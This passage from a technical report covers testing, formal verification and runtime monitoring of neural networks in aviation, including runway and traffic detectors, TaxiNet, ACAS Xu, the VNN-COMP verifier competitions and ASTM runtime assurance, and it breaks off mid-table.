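EASA defines an edge case as a rare value of one operational design domain (ODD) parameter, and a corner case as a rare combination of at least two. Testers include far more of both in their tests than an aircraft would meet in service. They also test beyond the ODD's boundary, because an aircraft can drift out of the ODD before anyone notices.

Bougacha and colleagues measured how well a runway detector works just outside its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD required the aircraft to be within 3° of the runway's centreline, as seen from the runway threshold, and set similar limits on its glide path and attitude. An outer band extended to twice these limits. They trained two copies of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. The copy trained only on runways inside the ODD found 57% of the 8,178 runways in the outer band, while the copy trained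 on both regions found 95%.

The second copy scored lower inside the ODD, at 0.63 against 0.70, but much of the difference probably came from the scoring rather than from the copy's wider coverage. The test counted each correct detection in the outer band as a false alarm. On a score that allowed such detections, the second copy was slightly ahead, at 0.698 against 0.688.

If the specification requires the runway outline to disappear outside the ODD, a detector that still finds 95% of runways there needs another component to remove the outline.

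Corner cases are too numerous to test one by one, so developers have begun to automate the search. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) tested AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. They defined 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. A language model chose which combination to try, an image generator produced the scene, and the researchers inserted the recorded movements of real aircraft into it. After each test, a statistical model updated its estimate of where failures were likely. At some steps, a choice based on this estimate replaced the language model's choice. The search found failures faster this way than when the replacement was random.

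This approach works best when failures share a pattern. In trials with coloured handwritten digits, the search did much better when the researchers had left one digit or one colour out of the training data than when they had left out ten unrelated combinations. The search could therefore miss an isolated weakness in the traffic detector.

Such a search concentrates on failures, so the share of tests that fail can't be used to estimate the miss rate in service. Testers also need to confirm each failure with real pictures, since the image generator may have caused it. The search also covers only the listed conditions. The list for AirTrack included sunset but not the direction of the sun, so testers could conclude that sunset was harmless after trying only scenes with the sun behind the camera.

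### Searches for worst-case small changes

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), a network steered a simulated aircraft along a taxiway 400 times, under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline. The researchers cautioned that real taxiways have skid marks, puddles and spots of paint, so good results in normal conditions were not enough. Even for normal conditions, 400 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence.

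One way to look for harmful changes uses the network's own mathematics. For each pixel, calculus shows whether making it lighter or darker would increase the network's error. The search then moves every pixel a small distance ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where x is the original picture, L is the error, and ∇ₓL lists how fast the error grows as each pixel gets lighter.

These changes are powerful because they all push the network's score the same way. Suppose the score is roughly a weighted sum of a million pixel values, and every weight has size w. Coordinated changes of ε to every pixel shift the score by 1,000,000εw. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 1,000εw. A network can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail after a coordinated change too small for a person to notice. Noise tests almost never find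 the inputs that cause these failures, and such inputs almost never arise by chance.

If the search finds nothing, a harmful change may still exist. Only a proof that covers every permitted change can rule that out.

### Whether digital attacks matter for airworthiness

EASA includes adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors, among those to consider when assessing robustness. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues instead searched for failures by varying weather, light and position. They argued that failures found this way could easily arise in the real world, unlike those that depend on changes to individual pixels.

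This argument is convincing for changes that exist only in the digital picture. An attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the network, and anyone with that access could substitute a recording of an empty sky. No improvement to the network would prevent this, so protecting the connection is a task for security. A safety assessment also cannot sensibly assign an attack a rate per flight hour, because the attacker chooses when it happens.

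Changes to the scene are harder to assign to either the airworthiness tests or the security assessment. A pattern painted on the ground or a light aimed at the lens can alter the network's input without anyone having access to the aircraft. If a similar change could happen by accident, the airworthiness tests should cover it, even if an attacker might also use it. If the change could only be deliberate, the security assessment should cover it, and any effect on flight safety should be reported to the safety team.

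Digital searches are still useful during development. If very small changes make the traffic detector fail on most pictures with glare but few ordinary ones, its margin in glare is probably thin, and the developers know to collect more pictures with glare.

### Checks for reliance on irrelevant cues

Some failures happen because a model has learned to use something irrelevant to the task. Fremont and colleagues found such a failure in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a wing-mounted camera to keep an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. They ran more than 4,000 simulations with random weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft had to get to within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55% of runs and left the runway in 9%.

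The researchers sorted the results by condition and found that TaxiNet performed poorly in the early morning and at a place where another runway crossed and hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, despite an excellent view of the runway. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

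*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports that a taxiing network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for something else. With the marking out of view, the aircraft taxied successfully. This test was convincing because only the suspected cue changed. From one starting position, the same network kept the aircraft on the runway in the morning but steered it off at night.

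For the traffic detector, testers could digitally erase the other aircraft from recorded conflicts. If the alerts continued, the detector would be responding to something else, perhaps a type of cloud that was common on the days the team staged encounters. They could also paste the aircraft into a different sky to see whether the alerts stopped. Editing can leave marks in a picture, so they should make similar edits to pictures without a conflict as a control.

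Such experiments test only the cues that someone suspects the model relies on. Galibert and colleagues judged statistical methods unsuitable for checking whether a model relies on relevant parts of its input, and recommended combining formal analysis with expert judgement. Testers should record how a model fails as well as how often. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), TaxiNet made markedly different kinds of error in bright and dark conditions.

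### MLEAP's findings on generalisation and stability

The MLEAP team also used generalisation bounds to try to predict performance on new data. The results were useful for the small collision-avoidance networks, which each had about 13,000 weights and were trained on more than 13 million examples. After training, four different upper bounds on the gap between the measured and true error ranged from 0.008 to 0.1. For two larger models, the bounds were too large to guarantee anything. The tightest was 15 for the dent detector, which had about 7 million weights and far fewer training examples, and 7 for the speech model, which had 310 million weights.

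Even the tight bounds applied only to the average error in the costs that the network assigned to manoeuvres. Two manoeuvres can differ in cost by as little as 1%, so a small error can change the advice.

A model can score well on one measure and still miss most of the damage it is meant to find, as happened in MLEAP's lightning-strike task. In one test, 98.9% of the strikes that a model reported were real, and the MLEAP report describes the model as achieving the project's objective. But the model found only 5 of the 13 strikes in the test pictures.

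EASA distinguishes two kinds of stability. Training is stable if small changes to the training data produce similar models. A trained model is stable if small changes to an input produce similar outputs.

Developers could check the stability of training by training ten traffic detectors, leaving out a different 5% of the data each time. If all ten missed about 0.05% of conflicts in ordinary light, but their miss rates in glare ranged from 8% to 35%, the training would be unstable for glare. Developers could check the stability of one finished detector by making small changes to its input pictures and seeing whether its alerts changed.

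A stable training algorithm does not guarantee a robust model. It could produce ten almost identical detectors that all fail when a few pixels change, while an unstable algorithm could produce a single good detector by luck. Approval of a frozen model depends mostly on how that model behaves. Training stability becomes important when the developers retrain the model, because without it they cannot predict what else will change.

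Galibert and colleagues found statistical methods suitable for checking the stability of both training algorithms and trained models, and for checking robustness in rare conditions. Formal methods were suitable for checking the stability of a trained model but probably could not handle a whole training algorithm, and most of their results applied only near particular inputs. The team therefore recommended combining methods. EASA uses "stability" for regular inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while the international AI standards the team reviewed use "robustness" for both.

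### Retraining on the failures

To fix TaxiNet's failures, Fremont and colleagues tried several ways of training it on more examples of them, with mixed results.

| Training data | Runs that met the requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Original set | 55% |
| New, more varied set of the same size | 82% |
| New varied set with conditions spread evenly | 83% |
| New set that emphasised the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% |
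| Varied set plus 20% more varied pictures | 85% |
| Varied set plus 20% from failures found by a search | 82% |
| Varied set plus 20% from the crossing | 73% |

Greater variety in the training pictures produced most of the improvement and removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. Emphasising the crossing raised the overall success rate slightly further but worsened performance over the rest of the runway. The training set had stayed the same size, and the share of pictures from the rest of the runway had fallen from 60% to 15%. Adding pictures of the crossing to the existing set did more harm than good, and the success rate was 12 percentage points lower than after adding the same number of varied pictures.

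TaxiNet was a simple prototype, so these figures don't predict what would happen with a modern network. But they show why JSP 936 requires teams to retest old behaviour after every update.

Suppose the traffic detector's developers retrain it on glare, and its miss rate there falls from 20% to 4%. If its miss rate in ordinary light rises from 0.05% to 0.08%, its overall miss rate is about 0.12%, still above the limit. The improvement would be obvious in a test of 100 glare encounters, where misses would fall from about 20 to 4. The increase in ordinary light would be very hard to detect, because the expected number of misses in 3,000 encounters would rise only from 1.5 to 2.4. Confirming this difference would take tens of thousands of encounters.

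Retraining is most likely to help when the model lacked examples and the picture contains enough information for a correct answer. If glare has saturated the part of the sensor where another aircraft should appear, more training pictures won't help, and the aircraft using the model needs another sensor or a restriction on use. At TaxiNet's crossing, where the markings were hidden, the retrained system rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline.

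Altered copies of existing pictures may not adequately replace new ones. When the MLEAP team used them to retrain a lightning-strike detector, its average precision fell from 54.5% to 39.9%. The test contained only 13 strikes, too few to show that the copies caused the drop.

Once developers train a model on its failures from a test, that test no longer provides independent evidence, because the model may have memorised the pictures. Using the results to choose between versions also weakens the evidence, even if the pictures stay out of the training set. Suppose developers try 20 versions, each exactly at the limit of 1 miss in 1,000, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test of 2,995 encounters. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be 64%. Versions tested on the same encounters tend to make the same errors, so the actual chance would be lower,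 but probably still well above 5%.

Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on one test set, but warn that without careful control this can invalidate the guarantees about performance on new data. A repaired model therefore needs to be tested on new data. If the repair addresses failures caused by glare, the new encounters should come from different days, airfields and aircraft.

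## Proving that a network stays within bounds

Formal verification goes further than a search for failures. It proves mathematically that every input in a stated set gives an acceptable output. The set can be infinite because the proof works with whole ranges of numbers.

Researchers most often prove local robustness, which means that a classifier's decision stays the same for every input within a distance ε of a given input x. If x is a picture, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to ε, in any combination. A locally robust decision can still be wrong. For example, a network may mistake a band of glare for a runway edge in every picture within ε of x. The proof also covers only pictures that close to x, so it gives no guarantee about the next landing approach.

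### Interval bounds by hand

Suppose a tiny network computes a score z = x₁ − x₂ and raises an alert if z is positive. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the score is 0.5. If each input can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. The score then lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The lower bound is positive, which proves that the network raises the alert for every input in these ranges.

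If each input can vary by 0.3, z lies in [−0.1, 1.1] and the proof fails. In this case, x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.8 are a real counterexample, because they give a score of −0.1 and no alert.

In larger networks, a failed proof may not mean that a counterexample exists. Many networks pass their intermediate values through a rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(z) − z, with z still in [−0.1, 1.1]. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(z) in [0, 1.1] and −z in [−1.1, 0.1], so it puts their sum in [−1.1, 1.2]. The true range is only [0, 0.1], because the two terms cancel when z is positive, and when z is negative the result is −z, which is at most 0.1.

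The calculation is loose because it ignores that both terms contain the same z. A result of −1.1 would require ReLU(z) to be 0 while z was 1.1. The network would meet a safety requirement that the result never fall below −0.5, but interval arithmetic could not prove that it does. Over many layers, this looseness tends to build up until the bounds are useless.

### Tighter bounds and case-splitting

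Better methods keep track of how each value depends on earlier ones. For z between −0.1 and 1.1, the graph of ReLU(z) never falls below the line z or rises above the straight line joining the graph's end points, which is (1.1/1.2)(z + 0.1). Subtracting z from both lines shows that ReLU(z) − z is at least 0 and at most 0.0917 − 0.0833z. That upper limit is greatest at z = −0.1, where it equals 0.1, so the two lines give the exact range, 0 to 0.1. Zero is also a valid lower line for ReLU(z), but using it would bring back the bound of −1.1.

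With many ReLUs in several layers, even well-chosen lines leave some slack, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases by the sign of z. ReLU(z) is z when z is at least zero and zero when z is negative, so each case is an ordinary linear problem. But every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, and 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so any verifier can be expected to take impractically long on the worst cases.

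Most leading tools therefore combine the two ideas in a method called branch and bound. They compute bounds, split on a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and recompute the bounds for each case. They drop a case once its bounds prove the property.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises uncrewed aircraft when to turn. Its developers stored the best advice for a huge number of encounters in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified avionics computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Together they need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It uses the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five options: "clear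 of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

Unlike the table, a network computes an answer for every input, including those between the table's entries. Earlier certification work had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that simulations cannot rule out faulty advice between the tested points. They built a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to an early prototype of the networks.

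Reluplex searches for an input that would violate a property, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities, by temporarily letting a ReLU's input and output disagree before repairing them. It splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often settled all the others. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, explains that the solver could postpone splits because it handles a ReLU as a single unit.

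| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Holds for all | 11 hours |
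| Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice within one region | 1 for each check | Holds for all | 83 hours |
| Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

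In total, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The 166 resolved cases took about ten days of computing. The failure in the last row confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

They also checked local robustness at five inputs to one network. At one input, they proved that the advice stays the same when each number changes by up to 0.1. The proof took four hours. At another input, changes of up to 0.05 could alter the advice, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. The acceptable size of change therefore has to be set separately for different inputs.

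Verifiers can now handle the same networks easily. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly larger set of 186 cases, each with a 116-second limit. Three verifiers resolved every case, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

### What current verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It uses graphics processors to compute straight-line bounds, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits problems into cases where necessary. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using an AI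 coding tool, came second with 3,108 problems settled.

The competing teams vote on which sets of problems enter the main track, so a success rate of 94% does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of useful networks. A deliberately simple entry, which looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits cases, settled 1,551 problems, so nearly half were fairly easy.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some of those problems allowed only one pixel to change. It settled only 125 of 200 problems for two vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, with fewer than 80,000 weights each. The transformer problems were hard partly because their designers had removed the easy cases.

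Developers can also train a network to make proofs easier, but this can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, but only 66.0% were both correct and provably robust to changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255. For changes of 8 steps, which a person would hardly notice, the figures for a second network were 57.2% and 35.5%. In the worst case, with a wider network, 14% of the pictures were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A cockpit camera that may miss only 1 aircraft in 1,000 needs far better figures.

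### Credit under DO-333

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant replace some reviews and tests of software with formal analysis. The applicant must write the requirements in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify every assumption. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The applicant must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer, because a proof about software cannot show that the hardware behaves as assumed.

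Proof is attractive for networks because it can show directly that a network's behaviour meets a high-level requirement. For example, an engineer can prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead, without writing low-level requirements for its weights. A valid proof also rules out violations of the requirement within the region it covers, so there is no failure rate to measure there, even where the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

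Soundness is a problem for some current tools. The 2025 competition included 50 false properties whose counterexamples were deliberately hard to find. The tool CORA reported 18 of them as proved, and NeuralSAT reported 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own developers had designed the test. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. These counts can miss false proofs for which no other tool found a counterexample.

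If an applicant relies on a verifier's answers without checking them another way, DO-178C requires the tool to be qualified, which means providing evidence that it is dependable. A good alternative is to have the verifier write out each proof for a small, separate program to check. It would then matter much less whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier. The competition's organisers regard making such proofs compulsory as a long-term goal.

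Completeness is a harder condition to meet. If proof replaces testing, DO-333 calls for other evidence in place of structural coverage, including evidence that the requirements define the output for every input condition. The ten ACAS Xu properties cover only selected input regions. EASA lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges of machine learning, and proofs about a few regions cannot establish that absence in the rest. A surrogate model like ACAS Xu could still meet the condition, because the lookup table it approximates defines the right answer. The developer could try to prove that the network agrees with the table everywhere except within a stated distance of the boundaries where the advice changes.

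Proof is also promising for networks that process a limited number of sensor readings. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components. The properties to be checked include robustness, whether the prediction stays within a required range under given conditions, and monotonicity, for example that signs of greater wear never lengthen the predicted life. In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 62 cases, proving 39 and finding counterexamples for 23.

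Camera networks have no table of right answers, so developers usually have to prove local robustness around sample pictures. The result depends on sampling, as a test result does. If a verifier proved robustness around pictures from 2,995 independent encounters, the formula for missed alerts would give 95% confidence that the network lacks this robustness in no more than 1 encounter in 1,000. A proof gives more information about each sample than a test does, but the developer needs just as many samples.

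### Pixel distance and fog

The changes allowed by a pixel distance bear little resemblance to weather. A simple model of fog replaces each brightness x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

x′ = (1 − t)x + tA,

where t is the thickness of the fog and A its brightness. With t = 0.3 and A = 0.8, dark tarmac goes from 0.1 to 0.31 and a painted marking from 0.5 to 0.59. The marking is still much lighter than the tarmac.

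To include this fog, a proof based on pixel distance would need an ε of at least 0.21, or about 54 brightness steps. But that distance also allows the marking to darken to 0.29 while the tarmac lightens to 0.31, which erases the marking. No network should give the same answer for such a picture as for the original, so the property is both false and undesirable. A proof might be possible with an ε of 8 steps, but it would exclude the fog.

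A better approach is to make t the only variable and prove that the decision stays the same for every t from 0 to 0.3. The fog formula becomes an extra layer in front of the network, and the verifier covers one range instead of a million. The proof still applies only to one original picture and to fog of uniform thickness, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

Kaulen and colleagues describe several benchmarks of this kind. In one, the camera moves or turns, and the leading tools settled at least 99 of the 100 cases. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres, a distance an airliner on approach covers in less than a millionth of a second.

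Another benchmark, for an aircraft taxiing by camera, joins the steering network to a second network that generates pictures from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that control the scene's appearance. A proof can then cover a whole range of positions, and six tools settled all 60 cases. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never includes the aircraft's own shadow in its pictures, the proof would not rule out failures like the ones TaxiNet had on sunny afternoons.

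### Errors in the specification

One property checked on the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be a poor requirement. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder was far away and slow, and 35 of the 36 networks violated it. According to Katz and colleagues, the violations were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That may be reasonable, but a team that relaxes a requirement after seeing the result should write down what it now considers acceptable and prove that, because otherwise it has no proof about that behaviour.

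A requirement that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again. For example, a network proved never to advise "clear of conflict" with an intruder ahead could still advise a turn into the intruder's path.

A NASA tool called Prophecy can help reviewers notice such gaps. Brat explains in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* that Prophecy infers rules from a trained network, each of the form "all inputs in this region lead to this output", and then tries to prove them. An expert could read the rules and spot one that makes no sense. But the rules describe what the network already does, so someone still has to decide independently what it should do.

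Most of these proofs also cover only a single output. ACAS Xu could give defensible advice at every moment and still alternate between left and right until the aircraft collided. Sasaki (2026) describes a companion competition for closed-loop verification, in which the tools analyse the network together with the movement of the system it controls. This comes closer to showing that the aircraft stay apart, which is what matters for collision avoidance, but the result also depends on the assumed movements of both aircraft.

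### From the verified model to the aircraft

The verifier usually analyses a file that describes the network, but the aircraft runs code compiled from that file. The two can give different results because computers round after each step, so the order of the steps matters. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, but 1 if it subtracts first. A compiler or a different processor can change the order of thousands of additions in a network.

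In the 2025 competition, some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software versions used to check counterexamples and stopped penalising counterexamples that missed by no more than 10⁻⁴. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results repeatable but doesn't settle which borderline cases are truly valid. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, which the reference computer does not perform. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers accepted that this did not guarantee soundness.

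A margin can allow for small differences between the verified network and the version on the aircraft. In the first hand calculation, the score was always at least 0.3. If engineers can show that the two versions' scores never differ by more than 0.01, the score on the aircraft is at least 0.29 and the alert still sounds. ACAS Xu chooses the lowest of five scores, and any two of them could shift by 0.01 in opposite directions, so a proof would have to show that the lowest score is more than 0.02 below the others.

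Larger changes require a new proof. To fit a network onto a small computer, engineers often round its weights to 8-bit integers, which can alter the outputs far more than a change in the order of additions. They should then verify the rounded network and test the compiled version on the aircraft's computer. The tests should also cover the software that prepares the inputs. If that software gives a distance in metres to a network trained on distances in feet, the proof remains valid, but the aircraft may get the wrong advice.

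## Limiting the harm from failures in flight and after changes

The traffic detector misses 20% of conflicts in low-sun glare, which brings its total miss rate to 0.25%, two and a half times the limit. If retraining doesn't fix this, engineers can design the rest of the aircraft so that the misses do less harm. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the architecture to guard against the failure modes that the hazard analysis identified.

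### Less authority and more sensors

A model does less harm if it has less authority. Under the severity ratings of Cima and colleagues, a detector that advises a pilot can be allowed to miss 100 times as many conflicts as one in an aircraft that flies itself, provided the pilot actually keeps looking out.

Conventional code can also limit a model's outputs. For example, it could prevent a taxiing network from steering more than 5° away from the runway's direction. At 10 metres a second, an aircraft constantly steered 5° off would still drift sideways at almost 0.9 metres a second and reach a runway edge 20 metres away in 23 seconds. The limit only slows the failure, but this may give the pilot or another component time to stop the aircraft. Limits don't help when a network fails to detect other aircraft, because "no aircraft" is a normal output.

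An independent sensor, such as a radio receiver, can detect some of the aircraft that the camera misses. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, and glare doesn't affect the receiver. Suppose 90% of conflicting aircraft broadcast and the receiver picks up 99% of those. If the receiver and the camera fail independently, together they miss about 0.03% of conflicts. But gliders and old light aircraft are less likely to carry a transmitter, and they may also be harder for a camera to detect. If half of the aircraft that the camera misses have no transmitter, the two systems together miss about 0.13% of conflicts, which is over the limit.

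### How runtime assurance works

In runtime assurance, simple components that engineers can approve by conventional means supervise a function that they can't approve that way, such as a neural network or a commercial product whose development records are unavailable. ASTM, a US-based standards body, describes this design in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021).

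Suppose a neural network chooses the flight path of a survey drone that must never descend below 50 metres. The protection works in four steps:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data, for example by comparing the altimeter with satellite navigation, and passes on only data that the other protective components can trust.
2. A safety monitor compares the drone's height with a trigger threshold, set somewhat above 50 metres.
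3. If the drone descends past the threshold, the monitor commands a switch to disconnect the network.
4. A recovery function, here a conventional autopilot, levels the drone and climbs.

The threshold depends on the total recovery time. In the 2017 edition of the standard, ASTM divided the response time into an input delay, a decision delay and a delay before the recovery function acts. Suppose these take 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 seconds. A drone descending at 10 metres a second loses 10 metres before the recovery begins. If levelling out takes another 3 seconds and 15 metres, the total recovery time is 4 seconds, and the threshold has to be at least 75 metres, plus a margin for gusts and sensor errors.

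If the drone descends twice as fast, it loses 20 metres during the response and, with the same braking, 60 metres while levelling out. The threshold then has to be 130 metres. ASTM allows thresholds that vary in flight, and this drone needs one that rises with its rate of descent.

The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. If it reconnects the network as soon as the drone climbs past 75 metres, the network may immediately descend again, and control could switch back and forth. Reconnecting at 100 metres would reduce this switching. In the 2017 edition, ASTM treated repeated recoveries in a single flight as a possible sign that the supervised function is faulty.

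In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the 2021 edition of the standard, which they helped to write. The monitor, switch and recovery function need the assurance level that the supervised function would have needed without them, such as level A if the network's job calls for it. This is achievable because they can be small conventional programs, and the recovery function can perform less well than the network as long as it keeps the aircraft safe.

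Designers must also check that, at every point in the drone's intended operation, a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. Where either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation. For example, in the German Aerospace Center's study of a cargo drone, ALAADy, if the drone crosses a geofence, the protection ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. Ending the flight is acceptable only because the ground inside the fence is unpopulated.

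Runtime assurance works well for the survey drone because an altimeter can measure the danger without using the network. Monitoring the traffic detector in the same way would require another means of detecting the traffic it missed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* identifies this difficulty for computer vision in general, where neural networks have no simple alternative. Without a second sensor, a monitor for the detector has to rely on signs that a miss is likely.

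### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What it checks | Possible use with the traffic detector | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODD | Measured conditions against the written limits | Warn when the sun is in the camera's view, using clock, position and heading | Misses conditions that nobody listed or no sensor measures |
| Out-of-distribution input | Whether the picture resembles the training data | Warn when the picture is unusually bright | The detector can fail on ordinary pictures and work on unusual ones |
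| Model uncertainty | The network's confidence, internal values or variation between repeated outputs | Flag a doubtful detection | The network can be confidently wrong |
| Output plausibility | Whether the output fits geometry, physics or earlier outputs | Flag an aircraft that vanishes between frames | Misses errors that are consistent with one another |

ODD monitors usually consist of simple rules, so engineers can verify them by conventional means. The monitor in the runway experiment from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring* checked the aircraft's position and attitude against six ranges. Before training, the researchers also used these ranges to filter their data, keeping only the 7,868 of 12,212 pictures that were inside the ODD.

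Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, propose using one formal model of the ODD both to generate test scenarios and to build the monitor. They are developing the approach in simulation. Sharing the model should prevent the tests and the monitor from using different limits, but if the designers leave a parameter out of the model, both will lack it.

To detect out-of-distribution inputs, the monitor in the runway experiment checked four properties of each picture: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects a picture if any property is among the most extreme values in training. If each property's limits exclude the most extreme 1% of training pictures, the monitor will reject between 1% and 4% of normal pictures. At ten pictures a second, that is 6 to 24 false alarms a minute, so the system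 would have to wait for several rejections in a row before warning anyone.

To detect the model's own errors, the researchers recorded the ranges of some of its internal values during correct detections. In flight, the monitor would flag any detection with values outside those ranges. This suits a runway detector, because failing to detect a runway during a landing is itself suspicious. But when a traffic detector misses an aircraft, the monitor has no detection to check, and the lack of one isn't suspicious because an empty sky is normal.

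Confidence scores have the same limitation, and they can mislead even when the system detects something. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to locate the four corners of a runway and estimate its own error for each. The estimates were close to the real errors on pictures like those in training. But the researchers warn that the network may be very confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar pictures, so they added a plausibility check borrowed from satellite navigation.

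The check finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and compares these points with the network's. If rᵢ is the difference for one coordinate and σᵢ the network's estimate of its typical error, the test statistic is roughly

S = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)².

Four corners give eight coordinates, and determining the aircraft's position and attitude takes six, leaving two spare. If the errors follow the expected bell curve, the chance that S exceeds a limit s is e^(−s/2). A limit of 13.8 would reject 1 good picture in 1,000, or 36 an hour at ten pictures a second. The network underestimated its errors, so Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing each σ by about 20%. Without that correction, false rejections would rise to about 300 an hour.

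Valentin and colleagues tested the check by shifting the far end of each runway by 184 metres. The faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones, but they tested only this one type of artificial fault and did not report a detection rate. The last step of the published algorithm is also reversed, so as printed it rejects small discrepancies and accepts large ones.

The check cannot detect errors that move all four corners together. If the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, the corners perfectly fit a possible aircraft position, but the wrong one. An independent position measurement would reveal the error.

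*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a system for a self-parking car. The system combines live measurements of weather, lighting and speed with the model's uncertainty and an assessment of its training data into one confidence score. A Bayesian network, which links these factors by conditional probabilities, calculates the score. Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulations can refine them.

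They demonstrated the idea in a driving simulator but didn't measure how many failures it caught or how many false alarms it raised. Some of the results need an expert's review. For example, one rule learned from simulation puts fast driving in heavy rain inside the ODD only when visibility is worse than about 2.6 kilometres. A single score could hide such a mistake, so engineers should keep the separate measurements too.

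### Common-cause failure and false alarms

Suppose the engineers add a monitor that warns the pilot when glare makes the traffic detector unreliable. If it gives a warning in 90% of the glare encounters that the detector misses, the share of all conflicts missed in glare without a warning falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. Misses in ordinary light add 0.05%, so the total is about 0.07%, which is below the 0.1% limit.

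A developer might instead measure how often the monitor recognises glare, whether or not the detector misses anything. A result of 90% on that test could mean either of the following:

| In 1,000 glare encounters | Independent failures | Failures with a common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
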